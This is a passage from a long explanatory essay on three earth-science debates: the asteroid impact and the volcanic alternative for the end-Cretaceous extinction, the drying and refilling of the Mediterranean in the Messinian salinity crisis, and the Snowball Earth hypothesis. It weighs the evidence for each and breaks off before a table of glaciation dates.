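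Schulte and colleagues replied that no animals had settled on the sea floor while the sandstone was forming, as they would have if it had taken thousands of years. The sandstone also contains shallow-water foraminifera. If they had lived where geologists found them, the sea level would have had to change by more than 500 metres, unrealistically fast. Keller also cited a thin clay near the Brazos River, below the boundary, as the original Chicxulub layer, but it has no spherules or shocked minerals and looks like volcanic ash.

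Later work strengthened the reply. In 2013 Paul Renne and colleagues dated the impact and the boundary to within about 32,000 years of each other. In 2016 an international team drilled into the ring of hills buried inside the crater and brought up granite that the impact had lifted from roughly 10 kilometres down. Above it lay about 130 metres of debris that Sean Gulick and colleagues think settled within a day. In 2021 Steven Goderis and colleagues reported finding the iridium anomaly in this core, just above the debris. Iridium from the dust of the same impact should have settled there, and its position is hard to reconcile with a delay of 300,000 years between the impact and the boundary.

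In 1998, researchers studying chromium isotopes in the clay found evidence that the asteroid was a carbonaceous chondrite, a dark, carbon-bearing type of meteorite. In 2024, Mario Fischer-Gödde and colleagues reached the same result with ruthenium, a metal related to iridium, and concluded that the asteroid had formed beyond Jupiter. The ruthenium does not match rock from the Earth's interior, so volcanoes could not have supplied the metals in the layer.

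### Whether the fossils died out suddenly

None of this proves that the asteroid killed anything. In *'Off-Limits to No One'?*, her history of the debate, Keynyn Brysse (2003) describes how the Berkeley palaeontologist William Clemens saw at once that the 1980 paper joined two hypotheses: that an asteroid hit the Earth, and that the impact caused the extinction. Only two-thirds of a page in the fourteen-page paper dealt with the impact's effects on living things, and the paper did not discuss the known fossil record. The only link between the impact and the extinction was that they seemed to have happened at the same time.

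Clemens doubted even that for the dinosaurs. At Hell Creek in Montana, he found the last dinosaur bones two to three metres below the iridium layer. He added in 1981 that geologists could not yet date the rocks precisely enough to tell whether the extinctions on land and at sea happened at the same time. Archibald, a former student of Clemens, points out that only one region in the world has a good record of land vertebrates up to the boundary.

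In 1982 Philip Signor and Jere Lipps explained why a sudden extinction can look gradual, a pattern now called the Signor-Lipps effect. The last individual of a species almost never becomes a fossil that somebody finds, so the last known fossil is older than the extinction. The gap is longer for rarer species. The table covers a case in which several species died out on the same day, when the top layer of a stack of rock was laid down. It gives the odds of what a collector would see, depending on the chance of finding a species in any one metre of the rock.

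| Chance of finding the species in each metre | Found in the top metre | Missing from the top 3 metres | Missing from the top 5 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 51% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% | 86% | 77% |

With ten species of each kind, the collector would find only 10 or 11 of the 30 in the last metre. About 14 would seem to have vanished more than three metres earlier.

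Dinosaur fossils are very rare. Russell, whom Brysse quotes, counted 311 skeletal fragments worldwide from the last nine million years of the Cretaceous, or about one for every 29,000 years. He thought it "crazy" to study the extinction by counting them.

The effect doesn't show that the extinction was sudden, because a real decline could leave similar fossils. Further collecting can distinguish a sudden extinction from a gradual one. If the species died together, collectors should find their fossils closer and closer to the boundary, but if they died one by one, their last known fossils should stay at the same levels. Peter Ward, whose work on ammonites changed many minds, at first found none in roughly the last ten metres below the boundary at Zumaya in Spain. After years of further searching there and along the coast, he found them almost up to the boundary. At Hell Creek, a systematic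 search by Peter Sheehan and colleagues in 1991 reduced the gap between the last dinosaur fossils and the boundary to 60 centimetres, and in 2011 Tyler Lyson and colleagues reported a horn within 13 centimetres of it.

The palaeontologist Michael Williams objected that a single fossil at the boundary closes the gap but doesn't explain why bones become scarcer on the way up. The objection is fair, but a decline before the end would not rule out the asteroid as the cause of the extinction. As the geologist Kenneth Hsü put it, "A bomb on an old people's home is still a disaster." In 2025 Andrew Flynn and colleagues described a varied group of dinosaurs in New Mexico from the last few hundred thousand years of the Cretaceous, which makes a general decline look less likely and adds evidence from a second region.

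The evidence for the plankton was much better from the start, because a spoonful of sediment can hold thousands of shells. At Caravaca, Smit found no change in the size or abundance of the foraminifera just below the boundary, and no trend in about 30 chemical elements. He inferred that no earthly cause could be responsible, because climate, sea level or volcanoes would have left earlier signs in the rock. This is an argument by elimination, like Cuvier's. It goes slightly too far, because it excludes a slow cause but not a short burst of eruptions, which might also have left no earlier signs.

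### The volcanic alternative

The eruptions that critics had in mind formed the Deccan Traps, an enormous stack of lava flows in western India. Dewey McLean of Virginia Polytechnic argued that their carbon dioxide had upset the climate and killed much of life on Earth. Charles Officer and Charles Drake of Dartmouth College attributed the boundary layer to volcanoes too, arguing that its iridium had come from deep inside the Earth and accumulated over many thousands of years.

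Officer and Drake's account of the layer failed. In the early 1990s six laboratories analysed samples from Gubbio without knowing which level each came from, and found only one clear iridium peak, at the boundary. The shocked quartz and the ruthenium also count against a volcanic source. But McLean's claim, which doesn't depend on where the iridium came from, survived.

The timing favours the asteroid over the Deccan eruptions. If three 10-kilometre bodies have struck in the last 540 million years, the chance of one landing within 32,000 years of a given extinction by coincidence is about 1 in 2,800. The Deccan eruptions lasted about a million years, and there have been roughly a dozen comparable episodes in the last 300 million years. A random moment therefore has about a 1 in 25 chance of falling within one, so the extinction's overlap with the Deccan eruptions is a much less surprising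 coincidence.

Base rates alone, though, would favor volcanism as the cause of the end-Cretaceous extinction. Vast eruptions also coincided with the extinctions at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago, and at the end of the Triassic, about 201 million years ago. No other great extinction has a generally accepted link to an impact.

The timing of the Deccan eruptions should settle how much they contributed to the extinction, but the measurements still conflict. In 2019 Blair Schoene and colleagues used uranium-lead dating and found a large pulse of eruptions within the 100,000 years before the extinction. In the same issue of *Science*, Courtney Sprain and colleagues used argon dating and found that most of the lava came out afterwards. Gas affects the climate more than lava does, and in 2020 Pincelli Hull and colleagues concluded from ocean temperatures that much of the gas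 had escaped well before the impact, warming the world by about 2°C, and that this warming had passed before the extinction. The same year, Alfio Chiarenza and colleagues found in climate models that an impact could eliminate the dinosaurs' habitats but the Deccan eruptions could not. But in 2023 Alexander Cox and Brenhin Keller calculated that volcanic gases alone could explain the changes in carbon and temperature.

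Most specialists now regard the impact as the main cause. Researchers have not settled whether the eruptions had already weakened some ecosystems, or whether they slowed or helped the recovery.

### How the impact killed

The original explanation of how the impact caused the extinctions needed more revision than the claim that an impact had occurred. Alvarez and colleagues thought that dust had blocked sunlight for several years and stopped photosynthesis. At the 1981 Snowbird conference, the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon calculated that the darkness would have lasted only months. The team accepted the correction. It also relieved many palaeontologists, who had argued that several years of darkness would have killed far more species than the fossils indicated.

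By 2010 Schulte and colleagues thought there had been too little fine rock dust to cause a catastrophic winter by itself. They gave a larger role to soot and to at least 100 billion tonnes of sulphur from the rocks under Yucatán, which could have cooled the surface by up to 10°C for years to decades. In 2023 Cem Berk Senel and colleagues measured dust grains from North Dakota and again proposed dust as a cause, estimating that photosynthesis stopped for almost two years. In 2025 Katerina Rodiouchkina and colleagues lowered the sulphur estimate to about 67 billion tonnes. These accounts all involve cold and darkness but differ on what caused them.

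Clemens thought the pattern of deaths was too complicated for any of this to explain. Marsupials, for example, suffered much more than other mammals. In a 1996 book, Archibald argued that a retreating sea had shrunk and broken up the coastal plains where dinosaurs lived. He claimed this explained the fate of 11 of 12 groups of land and freshwater vertebrates, whereas an impact and volcanism together explained only 5. This comparison is weaker evidence against an impact than it looks, because the expected effect on each group depends on how the impact killed, which nobody had settled, and because the sea had retreated at other times without a mass extinction. But Archibald was right that advocates of the impact had to explain which groups survived as well as which died.

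### Who accepted what, and when

*Science observed*, a conference abstract by the historian William Glen, describes the first reception of the hypothesis as sceptical and cool, but the reception soon improved. The Snowbird conference, held sixteen months after the Alvarez paper appeared, produced a volume of 48 papers, 28 of them on the frequency, evidence and physical effects of impacts.

In 1984, Antoni Hoffman and Matthew Nitecki surveyed 627 scientists in six groups, and in October 1985 the journalist Malcolm Browne polled a meeting of vertebrate palaeontologists. Brysse calculated the overall percentages for 1984 from the results Hoffman and Nitecki published for each group.

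| Answer | All scientists, 1984 (627) | Palaeontologists and readers of *Paleobiology*, 1984 (403) | Vertebrate palaeontologists, 1985 (118) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impact caused the extinction | 16% | 14% | 4% |
| There was an impact, but it was not the cause | 31% | 32% | 43% |
| There was no impact | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| There was no mass extinction | 10% | 12% | 27% |
| None of these | 22% | 23% | 15% |

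Four years after the paper, about 60 percent of the scientists who chose an answer accepted the impact, well before anyone had identified the crater. Even among the vertebrate palaeontologists, 56 percent accepted it. But they rejected the claim that it had killed the dinosaurs. At a 1986 meeting of dinosaur specialists in Alberta, 38 of the 50 attendees voted for a gradual extinction and 4 for a catastrophic one.

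An obvious weakness of these polls is that 182 of the 300 people at Browne's meeting didn't take part. Brysse suggests that some were reluctant to oppose the impact hypothesis in public. McLean told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that his opposition had put his tenure at risk. This is his own account, but the complaint would be strange if the profession had simply rejected the hypothesis.

In late 1996 the engineer Cyril Galvin questioned people at four scientific societies in Washington. All 12 palaeontologists who replied accepted that an impact had occurred. Asked whether it had caused the extinction of the dinosaurs, six said yes, four said no, and two ticked more than one answer. The disagreement continued even after Schulte and 40 co-authors concluded in a 2010 review that the Chicxulub impact had triggered the mass extinction. Two months later Archibald, Clemens and more than two dozen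 colleagues replied in *Science* that the extinction had several causes.

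## The drying of the Mediterranean in the Messinian salinity crisis

In the early 1970s, Kenneth Hsü helped to propose that the Mediterranean Sea had dried out between five and six million years ago. Geologists already knew of thick deposits from that time, of kinds that form when seawater evaporates. Gypsum about 100 metres thick lies between marine rocks in several parts of Italy, and mines in Sicily reach beds of salts 400 to 600 metres thick. The Italian geologist Raimondo Selli had called the period when they formed a "crisis of salinity" and dated it to the Messinian, the last stage of the Miocene epoch. But these deposits were on land and could have formed in shallow lagoons or bays.

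### What the Glomar Challenger recovered

Survey ships that sent pulses of sound into the Mediterranean floor got a strong echo from a hard layer under the soft mud in both the western and eastern basins. Geologists called this layer reflector M. In places, domes of lighter material had pushed up through it, as buried salt does. In 1970 the American ship *Glomar Challenger* drilled into the layer on the thirteenth expedition, or leg, of the Deep Sea Drilling Project.

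The cores contained evaporites, the minerals that evaporating water leaves behind. Several details suggested that they had formed in shallow water or on dry land, although some came from more than 3 kilometres below the surface of the present sea:

- South-east of the Balearic Islands, the drill recovered nodules of anhydrite (calcium sulphate) packed together in a pattern like chicken wire. Similar nodules grow in the damp ground of tidal flats on the Persian Gulf.
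- The same hole contained diatoms, which are single-celled algae, of kinds that live on the bottom or on rooted plants. They need sunlight, which doesn't reach a deep sea floor.
- Gypsum from the Tyrrhenian Sea had wavy layers like those that mats of algae make on tidal flats.
- West of Sardinia, a crack 3.5 centimetres deep ran through a sandy bed between layers of rock salt, as if the bed had dried and shrunk. The salt's bromine content also varied sharply over 1.5 centimetres. In a deep pool, so little salt could settle without noticeably changing the brine.

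Ordinary deep-sea mud lay directly above the evaporites. In *Late Miocene Desiccation of the Mediterranean* (1973), Hsü, Ryan and Cita concluded that a deep sea had dried out and later refilled.

Buried river gorges supported the hypothesis that the Mediterranean had dried up. A river cannot cut its valley far below the surface of the sea it flows into, so a very deep gorge implies that the sea was once much lower. In the 1950s, boreholes in southern France had shown that more than 1,000 metres of marine sediment filled an old valley of the Rhône. The geologist Georges Denizot had already inferred that the Mediterranean had shrunk to brackish ponds and lagoons. In Moscow, I. S. Chumakov read a translated newspaper report about the expedition that had drilled into the Mediterranean seabed, and sent the expedition his findings from the Nile. About 1,200 kilometres from the coast, the river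 had cut more than 100 metres into granite, and marine mud had then filled the gorge. He thought the sea had fallen by 1 to 1.5 kilometres.

Denizot and Chumakov had described these gorges before anyone drilled the deep floor. That made them better evidence than another core, because a gorge cut in granite would still need explaining even if geologists were wrong about how anhydrite forms.

### The salt budget

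If the Mediterranean had simply been cut off and evaporated once, it would have left far too little salt. Krijgsman, Rohling and colleagues (2024), in *Causes and consequences of the Messinian salinity crisis*, calculate that 3,000 metres of seawater contains enough for about 40 metres of halite, or rock salt. The deep basins hold about 2.5 kilometres of it. The sum for the whole sea, in rounded figures, is as follows:

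1. The present Mediterranean holds about 3.75 million cubic kilometres of water. With 36 kilograms of salt in each cubic metre, that comes to 135 trillion tonnes.
2. At 2.2 tonnes per cubic metre, this would make about 61,000 cubic kilometres of solid salt.
3. Geologists estimate that the crisis left more than a million cubic kilometres, which is the salt of at least 16 Mediterraneans.

The salt could have built up as the sea dried and refilled 16 times, or as the Atlantic kept flowing in to replace the water that evaporated. Steady inflow would have supplied the salt fast enough. *Kilometric sea level changes during the Messinian salinity crisis* (García-Castellanos, Heida and colleagues, 2025) uses estimates in which evaporation exceeded rain and river water by 57,000 to 68,000 cubic metres a second. At 60,000, the Atlantic would have replaced about 1,900 cubic kilometres of water a year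 and delivered the salt of 16 Mediterraneans in about 32,000 years.

Today Atlantic water enters the Mediterranean at the surface through the Strait of Gibraltar, while saltier, denser water flows out underneath, over a sill 284 metres deep, and removes salt about as fast as the inflow brings it. Rock salt could accumulate only if the link to the Atlantic let seawater in but was too shallow for brine to get out.

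In a simplified model by Krijgsman and colleagues, gypsum forms when the water over the sill is between 13 and 22 metres deep, and halite when it is less than 13. The real depths would have been somewhat greater because of friction. Movements of the Earth's crust had raised the sea bed in the gateway as Africa converged with Europe. Once the water there was this shallow, a change of about 10 metres in sea level could switch the Mediterranean between depositing gypsum and depositing ordinary mud, which may help explain why the two alternate some 16 times in the older deposits.

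If inflow matches evaporation, the sea's level stays constant while salt builds up. All the salt could therefore have settled in a full sea, and its volume, though impressive, doesn't show that the water level fell.

### The rival accounts

At a symposium on the Messinian in Utrecht in March 1973, most of the more than 170 attendees found it easier to believe that shallow basins had dried up and their floors had sunk afterwards. Others accepted a deep basin but thought the salt had settled through deep brine, as the geologist Robert Schmalz had proposed for other deposits. Those who accept a large fall in water level, or drawdown, still disagree about its size.

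| Account | Depth of the basin | Water level | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow basin that sank later | 200 to 500 m | Low | No more than a few hundred metres of rock eroded from its margins |
| Deep brine | Kilometres | Close to the Atlantic's | Salt with steady bromine levels, and no soils or river valleys far down the slopes |
| Partial drawdown | Kilometres | Hundreds of metres to about 2 km lower | River valleys on the upper slopes, but lasting brine in the deepest parts |
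| Near-complete drying | Kilometres | Lower still, with scattered salt lakes | River valleys down to the deepest floors, and the last salts to form from brine |

The shallow-basin hypothesis was the first to fail. Oil companies drilling off southern France found an eroded surface that continued down the slope to the edge of the salt, 3.5 kilometres below the present sea. Later sinking could explain the surface's depth, but rivers draining into a basin 500 metres deep could not have removed the older sediment missing from it, which was up to a kilometre thick. A shallow floor would also have had to sink by kilometres almost as soon as the crisis ended, because deep-sea mud rests directly on the evaporites.

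The deep-brine account turned out to be partly right. In the Realmonte mine in Sicily, the lower salt has a steady bromine content of about 400 parts per million, as expected of salt that formed in a thick body of brine. Then the bromine drops abruptly to 20 parts per million or less. Fissures filled with red mud run as much as 6 metres down from the top of the lower salt, so the salt seems to have formed in deep brine and later been exposed to the air.

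Some of the original evidence for drying also became weaker. In 1975 another drilling expedition sampled the deepest part of the Ionian Sea and found that oxygen isotopes in the sulphate beds changed steadily upwards, as they would in one large body of slowly evaporating brine. This made it hard to maintain that every bed of anhydrite nodules had formed on a tidal flat. The thick gypsum on land, which geologists now date to between 5.97 and 5.60 million years ago, shows no sign of having dried out, and the Mediterranean was still full when it formed. Hsü and his colleagues had been right to infer a low sea, but some of the minerals they relied on can also form under deep water.

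### How far the water fell

Krijgsman and colleagues give a range of 600 to 2,000 metres for the greatest fall in sea level, which most accounts place during or after the period when the halite was deposited. Much of this range is based on buried erosion surfaces. Off eastern Spain, seismic reflection surveys have mapped a branching network of valleys that reaches about 3 kilometres below present sea level and contains meanders and river terraces. Geologists have to correct that depth for the weight of later sediment, which pushed the sea floor down, and for the loss of water during the crisis, which let the sea floor rise.

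The 600-to-2,000-metre estimates assume that all the erosion happened in open air. Krijgsman and colleagues note that dense, salty water flowing down the slopes may have caused some of it, and other researchers attribute the flat top of the salt off Israel to water dissolving it from above. These objections are reasonable for individual surfaces, but they don't fit the Spanish valleys well, which look like a river system in every respect and contain cemented river gravel.

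*Chlorine isotopes constrain a major drawdown of the Mediterranean Sea* (Aloisi, Moneron and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that does not depend on erosion. Chlorine has two stable isotopes, and growing salt crystals take up slightly more of the heavier one. If salt forms faster than seawater brings in new chlorine, the chlorine left in the brine becomes isotopically lighter, and so does the chlorine in salt that forms later. The isotopes therefore indicate how fast the salt built up relative to the inflow of chlorine.

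Aloisi and colleagues found that the salt formed in two phases. For about 35,000 years it formed only in the east, in a sea still full of brine. Then, in less than 10,000 years, the water fell by 1.7 to 2.1 kilometres in the east and about 0.85 kilometres in the west, and salt formed in both basins. Even then, brine more than a kilometre deep remained in the lowest parts of the eastern basin. This is good evidence for a large drawdown, because it comes from the chemistry of the salt and agrees with the evidence from the valleys. The size of the drop is less certain, because calculating a water level from isotopes requires a model of the sea's shape and inflow. The western figure is especially hard to check, because drills have reached only the top of the deep salt there.

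Some chemical evidence seems to point to a larger fall in sea level. Pools of very dense brine on the eastern sea floor probably come from dissolved bischofite, a magnesium salt that forms after seawater has evaporated to less than 1 percent of its original volume. According to *The discovery of Lake Hephaestus, the youngest athalassohaline deep-sea formation on Earth*, this supports the view that the eastern Mediterranean evaporated almost completely. But the water in a deep basin that keeps receiving seawater can also become that concentrated over time without the basin emptying. Krijgsman and colleagues leave open whether bischofite required a fall of more than 1.5 kilometres.

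The last 200,000 years of the crisis are the most confusing. Mud from this stage contains the shells of small animals that lived in shallow, brackish water. Drilling has recovered such mud from as deep as 2,600 metres below sea level, but similar deposits occur up to 100 metres above sea level near Málaga. The deep mud suggests that the Mediterranean was almost empty, while the deposits near Málaga suggest that it was almost full.

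García-Castellanos and colleagues think both are right, at different times. They modelled the Mediterranean together with the Paratethys, a system of huge lakes around the present Black and Caspian Seas. Lakes without an outlet to the ocean grow or shrink until evaporation from their surfaces balances the water they receive. In the model, rivers cut down the outlets of the Paratethys and a neighbouring lake by 50 and 74 metres, and together the two shrank by 635,000 square kilometres. At 1.2 metres of evaporation a year, this reduced evaporation by 24,000 cubic metres a second, and that water flowed into the Mediterranean instead. Because the Mediterranean has steep sides, it had to rise a long way before its surface grew by the same area. Its level rose from about 1,700 metres below today's to 222 metres below in the last wet period.

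This explains how a single stage could have left evidence of such different water levels. It doesn't establish that the levels changed this way, because the result depends on the assumed rainfall and rock hardness, and on a reconstructed landscape that García-Castellanos and colleagues call approximate.

### How fast the water returned

Even with no inflow, evaporation would have taken about 2,000 years to empty the Mediterranean, or longer given that its surface shrank as it dried, so only the refilling could have been sudden on a human timescale. Normal seawater returned 5.33 million years ago, at the start of the Zanclean, the first stage of the Pliocene. In 2009 García-Castellanos and colleagues argued that it returned in a catastrophic flood through Gibraltar. Water spilling over a sill erodes it, letting in more water, which erodes it faster.

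Discover's *Ancient Flood Left Its Mark in the Mediterranean Sea* reports the earlier estimates that 90 percent of the refilling took between a few months and two years, and that the sea rose by 10 metres a day or more at its fastest. CNRS, the French national research organisation, estimated that the sea lost about 70 percent of its water during the crisis. Returning 90 percent of that water in two years would take an average flow of about 37 million cubic metres a second, more than twice the highest estimate for the peak of the Missoula floods.

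The Atlantic would have filled the western basin first and then poured into the eastern one near Sicily, so researchers looked there for traces of the flood. In *Evidence of the Zanclean megaflood in the eastern Mediterranean Basin* (2018), Aaron Micallef and colleagues reported a buried mass of jumbled sediment in the western Ionian Sea, between the Messinian salt and the later marine mud. They suggested that it was the largest known megaflood deposit on Earth. A large submarine landslide can also leave jumbled sediment, so the deposit by itself was weak evidence of a flood.

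In *Land-to-sea indicators of the Zanclean megaflood* (2024), Micallef, Barreca and colleagues described more than 300 streamlined ridges on land in south-east Sicily, aligned with the expected direction of the flow. They also found unsorted broken rock and, offshore, a buried channel 20 kilometres wide that connects the ridges to a submarine canyon. The ridges and channel are what one would expect if deep, fast water had crossed Sicily into a much lower eastern basin, and a landslide would not explain them together. García-Castellanos co-wrote this study too, so it is not an independent check on his hypothesis.

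Other geologists have proposed that water from the Paratethys filled the basin before the Atlantic broke through, or that the sea had never fallen far. In many places the marine mud lies on the Messinian deposits with no sign of major erosion between them, but this is only weak evidence against a flood, because the current would have been violent near the gateways and much gentler elsewhere. The Paratethys proposal is harder to dismiss. The 2025 model by García-Castellanos and colleagues opens Gibraltar during a dry period, when the Mediterranean is low. If the strait had opened in the wet period about 14,000 years earlier, the Atlantic would have had only 222 metres left to fill.

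Geologists now accept that a salt crisis affected the whole Mediterranean for about 640,000 years and that its main cause was a restricted link to the Atlantic. Most also accept that there was a large drop in sea level, and Krijgsman and colleagues treat the final flood as established. But nobody has found evidence of the water's depth as decisive as shocked quartz was for the asteroid impact. A core through the deep salt in the western Mediterranean might provide it.

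## Snowball Earth

Geologists agree that ice sheets reached the sea near the equator at least twice between about 720 and 635 million years ago, but they disagree about how much of the planet the ice covered. According to the snowball Earth hypothesis, it covered the whole planet, oceans included, for millions of years. Geologists call the first of these glaciations the Sturtian and the second the Marinoan, after places near Adelaide in South Australia.

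### Earlier claims of ice in the tropics

The idea of a global ice age had a poor record. *Frozen in Time* (Eyles, 2004), a history by a critic of the Snowball Earth hypothesis, begins with the Swiss naturalist Louis Agassiz, who argued in 1837 that a recent ice age had wiped out all life. He was right that glaciers had once been far larger, but when he went to Brazil in 1865 and looked for traces of them in the tropics, he mistook deeply weathered igneous rock for glacial debris.

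In the 1920s the Toronto geologist A. P. Coleman cited ancient glacial rocks in India and Africa as evidence that ice had spread across the tropics. He rejected continental drift, which explains the rocks better, since India and Africa were much closer to the South Pole when the rocks formed. Geologists who shared his view also relied on the Squantum Tillite, a jumbled rock near Boston that met 14 of 15 criteria for a glacial deposit. Geologists later found that underwater slides had formed it.

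In 1964 the British geologist Brian Harland made the claim again for glacial deposits from the late Precambrian, shortly before animals became common. The deposits occurred on nearly every continent, and magnetic measurements placed some near the equator. Many also contained pieces of limestone and dolomite, carbonate rocks that usually form in warm seas. Harland was largely right about the ice, but later heating had reset the magnetism he relied on. In 1974 L. J. G. Schermerhorn replied that many of the supposed glacial beds were submarine debris flows, and that they were now scattered around the world because the continents had since moved apart. A geologist who knew this history had good reason to consider tropical ice sheets unlikely before seeing new evidence.

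### How the ice runs away

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko approached the question from physics, in *Effect of Solar Radiation Variations* (1969). The paper's main argument was that changes in volcanic activity had caused past changes in climate. Schrag, in *A Faulty Foundation Supports a Powerful Idea*, calls that argument false. The lasting part was a feedback between ice and sunlight, which works like this:

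1. Something cools the Earth a little, and sea ice spreads from the poles.
2. Open sea reflects about 10 percent of the sunlight that hits it, sea ice about 60 percent and fresh snow up to 90 percent. The Earth therefore absorbs less heat and cools further.
3. More ice forms. At high latitudes each round of cooling is smaller than the last, so the ice stops at a new edge.
4. Nearer the equator, a degree of latitude covers more area and receives stronger sunlight. A one-degree advance at latitude 30 whitens about two and a half times as much of the Earth as the same advance at latitude 70. Beyond a critical latitude, each degree of new ice cools the planet enough to freeze at least one more degree, and the ice does not stop before the equator.

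*The supercontinent cycle and Earth's long‐term climate* puts the critical latitude at about 30 degrees, while in *Gen-EBM* (2026), a climate model, the collapse begins at about 40 degrees.

The temperature of the frozen planet follows from the balance between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it radiates:

S(1 − A)/4 = fσT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, A is the albedo (the share of sunlight reflected), T is the mean surface temperature in kelvins, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The 4 is there because the Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that catches the sunlight. The last term, f, is the fraction of the surface's heat radiation that escapes to space. It would be 1 without a greenhouse effect and is about 0.61 now.

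*Snowball Earth climate dynamics and Cryogenian geology-geobiology* (Hoffman, Abbot and colleagues, 2017) describes models in which the frozen planet has an albedo of 0.6, meaning that it reflects 60 percent of sunlight. The models set incoming sunlight at 1,285 watts per square metre because the Sun was about 6 percent dimmer then. Without a greenhouse effect, the planet's temperature T is given by σT⁴ = 1,285 × 0.4 / 4, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, so T is 218 kelvins, or −55°C.

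| Case | Sunlight (watts per square metre) | Albedo | Mean temperature, no greenhouse | Mean temperature, today's greenhouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,367 | 0.3 | −18°C | 15°C |
| Dimmer Sun, no extra ice | 1,285 | 0.3 | −22°C | 10°C |
| Dimmer Sun, frozen planet | 1,285 | 0.6 | −55°C | −27°C |

The temperature of a newly frozen planet would probably be between the last two figures in the bottom row, because very cold air holds little water vapour and would trap less heat than today's air. *Resilience of Snowball Earth to Stochastic Events* (2024) calculates about −29°C with a similar formula, and *The supercontinent cycle* gives about −50°C. *Amplified Cooling Of Snowball Earth From A Salt-albedo Feedback* (Cowing, 2026) reports that salt would make the planet colder still, because at very low temperatures it crystallises on bare sea ice and reflects more sunlight.

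The table also shows that a dim Sun alone would have cooled the Earth by only about 5 degrees. Something else had to push the ice to the critical latitude, and *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth* points out that the Sun was also dim during the billion years before the Sturtian, which had no glaciation. The leading candidate is a series of huge eruptions in what is now Arctic Canada, then on the equator. The lavas may have covered more than 3 million square kilometres, and their best dates match the start of the Sturtian. Sulphur from the eruptions could have formed a haze that reflected sunlight, and fresh basalt removes carbon dioxide from the air as it weathers. The impact study instead proposes an asteroid as the trigger, but so far it has only calculated what an impact could do, whereas geologists can sample and date the lavas.

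### How a frozen planet could thaw

The same physics once seemed to rule the hypothesis out. An ice-covered planet reflects so much sunlight that it stays frozen even after the original cause of the cooling has gone, so it seemed that if the Earth had ever frozen completely, it would still be frozen. In *Gen-EBM*, the ice survives even at 0.78 of the Earth's present distance from the Sun, where sunlight is about 1.6 times as strong.

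In 1981 James Walker, Paul Hays and James Kasting explained how a frozen Earth could thaw. Volcanoes constantly add carbon dioxide to the air, and rain removes it by reacting with silicate rocks. On a frozen planet it does not rain, so the gas accumulates. They calculated that even today's volcanoes would supply one bar of carbon dioxide, about the pressure of the whole present atmosphere, in 20 million years. Estimates of the amount needed to melt the ice range from about 1 to 10 percent of the atmosphere. At the rate they calculated, that would take between 200,000 and 2 million years, or longer if the ocean and the rocks under it absorbed some of the gas. Once open water appeared in the tropics, the feedback would run in reverse. The ice would retreat towards the poles in about 2,000 years, leaving a dark ocean under a very strong greenhouse effect.

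Joseph Kirschvink, a specialist in rock magnetism at Caltech, combined the runaway freezing, the eventual thaw and the puzzling rocks into one hypothesis. He presented it to a research group in 1989, according to Caltech's *Who originated the concept of snowball earth?*, and coined the name "snowball Earth". *Late Proterozoic Low-Latitude Global Glaciation* (Kirschvink, 1992) is only seven paragraphs long, but it makes testable predictions: the glacial deposits should be about the same age everywhere, rock sequences should look alike on different continents, and iron should have built up in an ocean cut off from the air.

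Few people pursued the idea until the geologist Paul Hoffman took it up. He worked in Namibia, where glacial deposits lie between thick carbonates. In *A Neoproterozoic Snowball Earth*, Hoffman, Kaufman and colleagues (1998) used carbon isotopes from these rocks to argue that life in the surface ocean had collapsed for millions of years.

### Evidence from the rocks

Magnetic grains in settling mud line up with the Earth's field, which is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles. The field's angle of dip, I, is related to the latitude, λ, by tan I = 2 tan λ, so a dip of about 38 degrees means a latitude of 21 degrees. Geologists place the Yukon at that latitude when the Sturtian ice arrived.

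Heat can reset this magnetism, as it did in Harland's samples, so geologists look for beds that have been bent. If the magnetic directions agree only after correcting for the bending, the rock acquired its magnetism before it was bent. Marinoan deposits in South Australia passed this test, and they had formed at sea level within a few degrees of the equator. This rules out both drift from a polar region and high mountain glaciers like those on Kilimanjaro as explanations, but it doesn't show whether the open ocean froze.

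In 2004, Eyles still thought that nobody knew when many of the rocks had acquired their magnetism. But the carbonates above and below the glacial deposits are separate evidence for a warm setting. Kirschvink noted that thick carbonates of this kind from the past 100 million years are known only within about 33 degrees of the equator. If ice reached the warmest coasts at sea level, colder places should have frozen too.

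Cap carbonates are layers of limestone or dolomite that lie directly on top of the glacial deposits on many continents. Later ice ages left no comparable layers. According to the snowball hypothesis, acid rain in a hot atmosphere full of carbon dioxide dissolved rock very fast after the thaw, and rivers carried the dissolved material to the sea, where it settled as carbonate.

Eyles objected that many of these carbonates were debris from older rocks, and that some were separated from the glacial beds by gaps or by tens of metres of sediment. This may be true of particular sites, but the Marinoan cap is a continuous pale layer with ripples made by waves, and it rests on the glacial beds without an obvious gap. Oxygen isotopes in the mineral barite from the cap, together with other chemical evidence, indicate that the air held about 100 times as much carbon dioxide as it does now, or roughly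 3 to 4 percent. This is good evidence that ice covered nearly the whole planet, because a planet with a wide belt of dark open water would have thawed at a lower level of carbon dioxide.

**Iron formations.** Iron dissolves in seawater that lacks oxygen and settles out when oxygen returns. Thick beds of iron-rich rock reappear among the glacial deposits after an absence of about a billion years, as expected if ice had sealed the ocean from the air. But nearly all of them date from the Sturtian glaciation, although ice should have sealed the ocean during the Marinoan glaciation too. Eyles attributed the beds to hot springs in narrow seas between separating continents. The 2017 review by Hoffman and colleagues also places the iron beds of the Yukon in a partly enclosed basin, where iron-rich water met oxygenated meltwater from a glacier. A local basin could therefore explain the beds almost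 as well as a frozen ocean.

**Carbon isotopes.** Living things prefer carbon-12, the lighter form of carbon, so burying their remains leaves heavier carbon in seawater. If life nearly stopped, the carbon in seawater should drift back towards the lighter mix that volcanoes release. Hoffman's team found such a shift in Namibia in 1998 and attributed it to the ice. However, *A major perturbation of the carbon cycle before the Ghaub glaciation* (Halverson, Hoffman and colleagues, 2002) reported that a large drop of 11 to 15 parts per thousand lies beneath the glacial deposits. The drop came before the ice, so the ice cannot have caused it. It may be a clue to why the climate cooled, but it is no longer good evidence that ice shut down life in the sea. *Testing the snowball hypothesis* adds that geologists have long had another explanation for the shifts, based on changes in ocean circulation.

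**Dates.** Before 2004 nobody had directly dated any of the glacial deposits, so a critic could reasonably suppose that glaciers had come and gone in different places at different times. Geologists have since dated volcanic ash by the decay of uranium to lead, and organic-rich sediments by the decay of rhenium to osmium. The 2017 review gives these ranges:

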